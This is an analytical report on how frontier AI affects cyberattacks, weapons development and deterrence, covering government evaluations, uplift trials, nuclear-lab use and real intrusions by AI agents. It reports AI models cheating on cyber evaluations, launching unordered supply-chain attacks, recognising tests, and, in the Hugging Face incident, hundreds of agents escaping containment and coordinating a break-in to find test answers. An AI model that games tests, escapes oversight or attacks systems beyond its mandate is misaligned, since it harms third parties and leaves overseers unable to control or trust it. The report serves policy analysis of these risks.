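More computing power also improves the results. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that multiplying the token budget by a given factor brought roughly the same gain each time, with no sign of a plateau. An attempt with Opus 4.6 at the full limit cost about $85, and an intelligence agency could afford far more.

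### How fast the scores have risen

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate where METR usually uses 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow to about 2.8 times its length at the slower rate and about 5.9 times at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI doesn't know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

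The tests have become too easy, which is part of the difficulty. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the results cannot show how much harder a task would have to be for the model to fail. It did this with only 2.5 million tokens per task, a low limit that AISI kept to compare new models with older ones.

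A separate study, summarized in 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, found that the best models had a time horizon of 3.2 hours at a 50% success rate. It included Opus 4.6 but not Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Cheating can also inflate scores. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model obtained the flag before they count a success.

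### What OpenAI means by Critical

OpenAI sorts its models by the harm they could do. *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines the company's High level for cyber as the ability either to develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws (zero-days), or to help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions.

Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the higher level, Critical, if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Hardened systems have extra protection against attack.

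On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical, the first model to which it had given that rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke through a hardened browser to run commands on the computer hosting it, and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

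The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to test the model, was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The two accounts may be compatible, since "hardened" covers many degrees of protection and the testers chose different targets. But the first part of OpenAI's definition requires success against many critical systems, and the company's announcement describes only a few. The Critical rating, which OpenAI gave its own model, is good evidence that Astra can do work that recently needed skilled specialists, but it does not establish that Astra could break into any system its user chose.

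### Attacks that nobody ordered

An agent with these skills may also attack something its user never told it to attack. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity) switched off. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder compromises something other people rely on, such as widely used software. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes the targets as simulated maintainers of open-source software.

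OpenAI's own tests had instead suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to misbehave. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard tasks to see whether they would try to compromise the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another simulation, OpenAI's monitors flagged the more serious kinds of misbehavior in 34 of Astra's 54,218 tasks, or about 1 in 1,600, compared with 73 of Sol's. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

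Astra may stay within some boundaries better than Sol and others worse. It is also more skilled, so it may carry out attacks that an earlier model would have tried and failed. OpenAI acknowledges that a model may recognize when it is being tested, which limits what the test results show about its behavior outside tests.

AISI's finding shows what could go wrong with a military agent, although it doesn't predict how one would behave. Suppose Avala orders an agent to disable one of Brenna's army supply networks, and the agent gets in by compromising a software company in a neutral country. Avala's leaders intended a limited attack but would now have to answer to a second government. Brenna couldn't easily tell whether Avala had ordered the wider attack. The danger is also practical, since AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its own tests acted against real people and organizations.

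### What practice networks leave out

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than well-defended networks. They have no defensive tools and nobody watching for intruders, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The designers also made sure a path to the goal existed. AISI concludes that models able to finish The Last Ones could attack small, weakly defended company networks once they had access, but says it does not know how they would do against strong defenses.

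Suppose an agent completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time when nobody is watching. If defenders have a 2% chance of catching it at each step, its success rate falls to about 31%, and if they have a 5% chance, it falls to about 12%. An agent that needed fewer steps or hid better would succeed more often, so stealth matters as much as finding flaws. Irregular found almost no progress in avoiding detection, with Astra succeeding at 52% of the tests and Sol at 51%.

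*AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that current AI systems completed a fair share of realistic attack tasks and sometimes got past protective software on individual machines. A human team that notices an intruder can do more than such software, for example by disconnecting part of the network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) sets out a useful way to measure the effect of active defense, by running the same attacking agent on the same network with and without AI defenders.

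Military systems add other difficulties. Much of their software is custom-made or decades old, and its documentation is secret, so a model would have seen little about it in training. Some of the equipment has no connection to the internet. Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial plant, resembles these systems more than a company network does, but results from it are still weak evidence of how a model would perform against a missile command system.

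A test on a cyber range also ends when the agent reaches its goal, whereas a military commander needs an effect that starts on time, lasts long enough and does not spread beyond its target. Suppose Avala has secretly gained access to Brenna's air defense network, and each month there is a 10% chance that a routine update or inspection removes it. After a year, the chance that Avala still has access is about 28%. Avala could not reveal its access to deter Brenna, because Brenna would then remove it. During a crisis, Avala would be tempted to use the access before losing it. If Brenna found the intruder first, it might conclude that an attack was about to begin.

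A criminal has an easier task than Avala because almost any victim will do. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of breaking into each of 100 companies, it will almost certainly get into at least one. Avala needs to get into one particular network on one particular night, so its chance is still 5%. Current tests are therefore better evidence about crime and widespread disruption than about a disarming cyberattack on nuclear forces.

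### Open models a few months behind

OpenAI can limit who uses Astra because it controls the computers the model runs on. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor every user or withdraw it later. Users can often remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the closed model that each open-weight model matched and comparing their release dates.

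AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on single tasks and Opus 4.5 on ranges. This was a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, at an estimated $46 for a full-length attempt on a range. The study summarized in *Import AI 452* found a similar lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5.

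Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, soon did better. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (2026) found that it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best closed models did so in 6 or 7. It completed 17 steps on average, close to the 16 reached by Opus 4.6, which was released about five months earlier. But it failed to produce the most serious kind of attack for any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the leading American models did so for 20 on average. A lag measured on one skill may therefore understate the lag on another. AISI also cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the leap made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same schedule.

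The spread of these models would give more governments and private groups the means to attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also describes one model saving time and money by building on the progress a different model had made in the same system. This would complicate attribution, the process of establishing who carried out or ordered an attack. If Brenna's investigators found traces of two intruders in a damaged power grid, they might blame the wrong one.

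### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Models that find flaws for attackers can also find them for a system's owners. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used models to look for mistakes in the setup of their own research platform. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes teams doing similar work on code published by British government departments. Attackers can also read that code, but the teams could share it with AI companies quickly because it had already passed security checks.

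Owners usually know their systems better than an intruder does and can test them openly. But finding a flaw doesn't protect an organization until someone develops a fix and the organization installs it, and an attacker needs only one unpatched system. Publishing a fix can also help attackers by drawing attention to the flaw.

Suppose defenders use a new closed model to find a set of flaws, and attackers get an open-weight model with the same ability 4 to 7 months later. If owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, about 6% are still exposed after 4 months and under 1% after 7. If the systems are old and owners fix only half of the remaining ones each year, 79% are exposed after 4 months and 67% after 7. The delay therefore protects almost all phones that update themselves, but does little for a power station whose operators rarely risk shutting it down. Operators of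 warships and missile sites are probably slow to fix flaws too.

The head start also depends on who gets it. OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, leaving OpenAI's other protections to catch the rest. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work. When that happens, open-weight models can help defenders. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that the AI platform Hugging Face used such models to fend off an attack by OpenAI's models.

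Governments can use early access to a model for attack as well as defense. If Avala's companies built the best model, Avala could repair its own networks while its intelligence agency searched for flaws in Brenna's. Brenna would be most exposed until it had a comparable model, and its old systems would remain exposed after that. Faster patching would strengthen Brenna's deterrence by denial. Where Brenna could not patch, it would have to rely more on threatening punishment, which would require knowing who had attacked it.

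## What trials and evaluations show about AI in weapons development

A cyberattack can take place entirely within computers, but making a warhead or a pathogen requires a factory or laboratory. AI might enable more people to make such weapons. Avala would then face enemies it cannot easily threaten, such as a small group with no territory. AI might also speed up research in countries that already have weapons laboratories, which would leave Brenna less time to respond. Researchers have tested the first possibility in studies with human participants, but evidence about the second comes mostly from the governments doing the research.

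### A trial with 153 novices

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with ordinary resources such as a search engine. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test of uplift, run between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. About half had only the internet, and the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

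The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

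The results for the separate tasks are more informative. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have somewhat reduced novices' chance of success or more than doubled it. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

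A modest gain per task could still matter if it applied to every step in making a weapon. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera describes a seven-step plan in which each step has a 50% chance of working, so the whole plan succeeds less than 1% of the time. If AI multiplied the chance at every step by 1.4, to 70%, the plan would succeed about 8% of the time, roughly ten times as often. But Olvera expects AI to help substantially with only one of the difficult steps, because the others are physical. Raising one step from 50% to 90% would give the whole plan only a 1.4% chance. The trial also left out several obstacles, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials and never had to combine the tasks into one project.

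### Why the novices failed

The result could mean that a chatbot cannot teach laboratory skills, or only that the chatbots of mid-2025 gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' chats and notebooks to try to find out which explanation was right. They looked at a task that begins with choices made at a computer and continues at the lab bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, which suggested that poor hands-on skill had stopped the rest. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench was 12 in 29, or 41%, instead of 21%.

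Those 29 may have been the more careful participants, in which case better advice would not have brought everyone else up to 41%, though it probably would have helped. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so they think a new trial might find more uplift. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of similar size with those models. METR (2026) notes that four new leading models came out while this trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, and METR recommends running such trials every six months.

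AI helps novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a test of virology troubleshooting, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices apparently lowered the scores, perhaps by asking poor questions or rejecting correct advice. This problem may shrink as people become more used to AI. In the laboratory trial, however, people who used AI more were no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

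People with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask precise questions and recognize bad answers. Half of the trial's participants came from biological fields, but the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped people grow cells. The trial also cannot show how many people would want to misuse what they learned. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

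### What the developers' thresholds mean

According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards in 2025, without waiting for the trial, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its policy, defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and Anthropic used to describe it in terms of help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now meets CB-2 only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development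 of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the threshold now seems harder to meet.

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and applies the same protections to Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's High level in biology resembles CB-1, since it covers models that could give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI first applied that level in July 2025, as a precaution. OpenAI's 2025 framework set no such level for nuclear weapons, which it listed as a subject for further research.

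These decisions are consistent with the trial because the developers and the researchers asked different questions. Hong and colleagues looked for evidence that AI helped novices. A developer has to decide whether it can safely assume that AI does not help them, and it may add safeguards when the evidence is unclear. "CB-1 reached" therefore does not mean that a novice has made a weapon with AI, or that anyone has shown that a novice could.

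In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November it reported an exercise in which teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours on stand-in problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days without the model, though this was not measured with teams working without it. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were. It seems to have made the teams much faster at reading and calculation without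 improving their judgment about what would work.

### Who checks the developers

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have changed its conclusion. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before its release. Anthropic still decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on the previous version, Mythos 5.1, and found that the decision relied heavily on exercises with human experts. Outsiders would find these much harder to repeat than an automated test.

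Other developers may have weaker evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did. The participants did no laboratory work, and Reflection says the result is not statistically significant. Since anyone can already download Kimi K3, the comparison is a sensible way to test whether releasing Beam adds to the danger, but it cannot show how dangerous Kimi K3 already is.

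Britain is trying to build more independent expertise. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a new AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the lab's budget may therefore come from the companies whose models it examines.

A threshold also protects people only if the safeguards it triggers work. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The 133 million figure counts exchanges with contractors, not attempts at misuse. The gap still shows that a company can decide a model needs a filter and then leave the filter off for some users.

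In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This is Anthropic's own account, and such research may have another purpose. If the account is right, the suspicious users were working scientists, a group that the trial with novices did not test. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

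### Inside the nuclear weapons laboratories

Government laboratories already employ people who know how to make weapons, so they mainly want AI to save time. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for American nuclear warheads. In August 2025, its laboratory at Los Alamos began running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer connected to a classified network (NNSA, 2025). Researchers at all the NNSA laboratories share Venado (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that they were using it to study how plutonium ages, which matters because old warheads contain old plutonium. Los Alamos National Laboratory also lists designing new materials among hundreds of uses of OpenAI's models across the national laboratories.

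These announcements show that weapons scientists have the models, but not how much the models have helped. Los Alamos National Laboratory's fact sheet *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (August 2026) sets more ambitious goals. The laboratory wants to train advanced models on its data from weapons tests and speed up every stage of design, experiment and production. It presented these goals as part of a case for sustained investment, not as results.

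The best documented result is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle about 11 feet long that carries no warhead and measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, by the head of NNSA (Williams, 2026), explains how NNSA's laboratories designed it. Engineers gave their requirements to a commercial AI model on a classified supercomputer, and the model produced thousands of options. Simulations on a second supercomputer narrowed these down. The engineers and the model then refined the design together, and people made the final choice. A factory 3D-printed the body in metal. In May 2026 the laboratories dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet in two flight tests, both of which NNSA (2026) called successful.

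NNSA says it developed Aires Tide 15 times more cheaply and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing. The comparison combines AI with 3D printing, so it does not show how much each contributed. Williams estimates a smaller cost saving, perhaps tenfold per flight test, though he may be measuring something different. He also says an industry team spent most of a year getting its AI model to run securely on Venado. NNSA does not say whether the sevenfold figure includes that time. A fairer test would have one team design a vehicle with AI and another design one without it, then build both with the same printer.

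Much less is publicly known about other countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory had bought advanced American chips despite a long-standing export ban. The purchases show that the laboratory wanted more computing power, but they do not show whether AI has improved a Chinese warhead or missile. No government is known to have published a comparison of similar weapons programs with and without AI.

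### What faster design leaves undone

Suppose a new missile and warhead take Avala ten years: two for design, three for testing and approval, and five for production. If AI makes the design work seven times faster, the program still takes 8.3 years. Doubling the speed of production would save more time, and doing both would bring the total down to 5.8 years.

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large facilities and years of work. AI reasoning can't replace the facilities or the material, which is probably why it helps a small group less in building a nuclear weapon than a biological one. For a state that already has the material, testing may be the greater constraint. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and its laboratories have since relied on simulations, old test data and experiments without a nuclear explosion. AI trained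 on that data should be most reliable for designs that resemble old ones. A novel design might work well in simulation but fail in reality, so officers may be reluctant to depend on it.

Faster ideas improve a weapon sooner when it can be tested quickly. Engineers can fly a small drone in the morning, find a fault and change the design by evening. A ballistic missile test takes months to arrange. Williams writes that the laboratories have to fit their flight tests into the armed services' crowded schedule, which was one reason for building Aires Tide.

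In biology, automation may reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Making a protein is far from making a weapon, and most small groups do not have a robotic laboratory, though a state could build one. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that experts can use AI agents to try far more designs than before, which might help a sophisticated program more than a beginner. Any such advantage would be difficult to measure because, as METR points out, expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and success in new research is harder to define.

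### How much warning a rival gets

Brenna's safety depends on how long it has between noticing Avala's new missile and facing it. Suppose Brenna notices when testing begins and needs six years to respond, perhaps by moving its own missiles or building a defense. In the ten-year program it has eight years of warning, two more than it needs. Faster design does not change this, because Brenna cannot see the design stage anyway. If production takes half as long, the warning falls to 5.5 years, half a year less than Brenna needs. If Avala also hides all its testing, Brenna notices only when production begins and loses another three years, leaving 2.5.

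If Brenna also used AI to cut its response time from six years to two, it would be ready even in the last case. But its leaders would have to trust that they could respond that quickly, and a cautious government might start building before it had seen anything. Shorter timelines could therefore weaken arms-race stability even if neither side had decided to build more.

Williams expects the opposite effect. He wants the United States to be able to produce "prompt, precise, and proportional" nuclear weapons beyond those already planned, quickly enough to influence adversaries' decisions. A rival would then gain little from introducing a novel weapon, because the United States could soon answer it. He calls this a "capabilities race" rather than an arms race. The argument has some force, since a government that can build a weapon quickly has less need to build it in advance. But this restraint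 is hard for a rival to see. Avala's leaders may intend to wait, but Brenna sees only a laboratory and a factory that could produce a new warhead before Brenna could respond, so its safest course might be to build first.

### What inspectors could still count

Arms control agreements have mostly limited things that satellites and inspectors can count, such as missiles, launchers and bombers. Neither can see a design stored on an isolated computer. Inspectors also learn less from finding factory equipment that can make many different things. Williams notes that SpaceX prints rocket engines on the same type of machine that made Aires Tide, so an inspector who found such a machine could not conclude that its owner was making weapons.

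AI companies may notice some weapons work before inspectors do, as Anthropic apparently did with the scientists it blocked. But a company can monitor only the people who use its service. The model at Los Alamos runs on computers with no outside connection, and Williams says only the US government receives its outputs. Brenna could get much the same privacy by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

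Plutonium, large factories and missile flights remain visible, so limits on them could still work, but inspectors would have to visit more often. Suppose a treaty caps Avala's missiles, and its factory could secretly make 10 extra a year. An annual inspection would catch the cheating before Avala had more than 10 extra missiles. If the factory could make 50 extra a year, inspectors would need to visit about every ten weeks to keep the possible excess at 10.

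Biological weapons are the hardest case, because a program needs little material and its laboratory can look like one that develops vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned them since 1975, but it gives no country the right to routine inspections. If Brenna learned that Avala had bought a robotic laboratory and a powerful AI model to run it, Brenna could ask what they were for but could not insist on inspecting the laboratory.

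## What real intrusions by AI agents show

AI agents have broken into many real computer networks, but there is no public evidence that one has built a weapon by itself. Hackers working for a government sent some of the agents. In the summer of 2026, agents that AI companies were testing also broke into other organizations' computers without being told to.

### A spying campaign that needed few people

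In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack organizations. Its staff spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing accounts and warning victims. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

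People chose the targets and had to approve the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack. Claude did most of the work of exploring networks, breaking in and sorting stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work overall, but that figure doesn't measure who controlled the operation. Someone who spends five minutes approving a six-hour operation still decides whether it goes ahead, so a threat of punishment could influence that decision.

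Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. The company published no network addresses or malicious files that others could have used to check it. It explained only in general terms how it calculated the 80% to 90% figure, and it gave no evidence for the link to the Chinese state. The hackers also relied mostly on standard open-source tools, many of which already automated parts of an attack. Anthropic may have had some reason to overstate its model's abilities, but publishing the account also meant admitting that hackers had used its product against governments. It also reported that Claude's output often exaggerated its results, for example by listing passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check them.

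### Tools that no single company can watch

Anthropic could stop GTG-1002 because the group was using Anthropic's own service. Such cases became less typical after July 2026, when someone using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program in which AI agents test a network's defenses by attacking it. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), Microsoft found that criminals, as well as Chinese and North Korean state groups, were using it. One group aligned with China went from choosing its targets to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

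ARTEX works with almost any language model, including models without safeguards. No single AI company can therefore see all of ARTEX's activity or block it, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026). The original author withdrew the code in October, but other developers had already copied it.

On 1 December the American agency that protects civilian government networks confirmed that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Several government departments had disclosed breaches in the preceding weeks, though investigators have not tied all of them to AI. On 4 December the New York Times reported that officials suspected hackers linked to China of using ARTEX against systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Department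 of Agriculture. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the CIA system was unclassified, that an earlier FBI alert about ARTEX did not blame China for the breaches, and that China denied responsibility. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* adds that it was unclear whether the attackers had done anything beyond their usual opportunistic probing.

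In November, Google described what it called the first fully automated cyberattack, carried out by Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). People still started the attack, but if Google is right, it then ran without the approvals that people gave in the GTG-1002 campaign.

### An attack that nobody ordered

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, an intruder entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had run the whole attack. Staff used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events within hours, but they still did not know which model the system used. They reported the attack to the police.

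The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could break into software, with some of their usual safeguards off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) says that OpenAI realized it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

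The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of those tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. The agents got out of their isolated environment and looked for solutions. They broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might have them. Most agents already had the right answer by then, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had found it. The software did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

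Nearly 700 agents took part in the attack, according to a Reuters report cited by the American broadcaster VOA. They coordinated through a message board they improvised on OpenAI's systems. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another paused over whether to run code on Hugging Face's computers, and a third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI acknowledges that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs. METR and Redwood Research, another research organization, independently investigated the agents' behavior, but OpenAI asked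 them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents spent the following week breaking into OpenAI's own network, and the public account of that week comes mainly from OpenAI.

Other agents have escaped too. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies whose agents escaped containment during cyber tests that summer, though an agent can escape without breaking into anyone else's system. These cases are weak evidence of how often agents escape, because a company can disclose only the escapes it notices.

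### Nobody to threaten

Brenna can threaten to retaliate if Avala's government attacks its networks, and Avala's leaders may hold back as a result. But the threat does not influence an AI agent that a company in Avala is testing, and nobody at the company has decided to attack Brenna.

The more government-ordered intrusions a state deters, the more likely it is that the next intrusion it suffers will be an accident. Suppose Brenna suffers six serious intrusions from Avala each year, four ordered by Avala's government and two caused by runaway agents. If a credible threat stops three of the four ordered intrusions, the share of accidents rises from two in six to two in three.

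If Brenna punishes Avala for every intrusion, Avala's leaders suffer even when they hold back, which gives them less reason to hold back. But if Brenna forgives accidents, Avala can order an attack and blame a runaway agent. Brenna might instead hold Avala responsible for careless companies, as governments often do with other dangers that cross borders. This could push Avala to supervise its AI laboratories more strictly, so deterrence would still have some indirect effect. However, Avala's officials could only supervise what the companies had noticed, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

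### Working out who did it

Investigators may be able to trace an attack to the computers it came from, but those computers often belong to other victims or to a company that rents them out. Investigators then have to identify the people involved and find out whether a government ordered the attack. Human hackers leave clues such as their working hours, favorite tools and repeated mistakes. Intercepted messages or a spy may reveal who ordered the attack.

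A public tool removes some of those clues. Suppose Brenna's investigators put the chance that Avala is responsible at 60% before they examine the software. If they find a custom program that appears in half of Avala's operations but only 1% of everyone else's, the chance rises to about 99%. If they instead find ARTEX, and Avala uses it as often as everyone else does, the chance stays at 60%. The users of ARTEX are also hard to identify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* links one of them, Storm-3358, to China, while Infobae describes it as a financially motivated group operating from Cambodia.

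AI agents are often easy to detect, though. Help Net Security reports that ARTEX does not hide its rapid bursts of requests by default. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that such tools generally sacrifice stealth for speed, but warns that later ones may be quieter. Hugging Face found the intruder quickly and could describe what it had done, but learned who was behind the break-in only because OpenAI came forward about nine days later. A rival government might not confess, and if it did but said a test had gone wrong, Brenna might not believe it.

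### An agent in the warning network

Suppose a company in Avala is testing an agent while Brenna's troops gather near the disputed province. The agent cannot complete its task, so it leaves the test environment to look for help elsewhere and finds a password belonging to a firm that maintains Brenna's early-warning radars. By the time Brenna's staff notice the agent, it is inside the network that carries radar data to the command center and is copying more passwords. Suppliers like the radar firm are plausible targets for intrusion, and *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes one such case.

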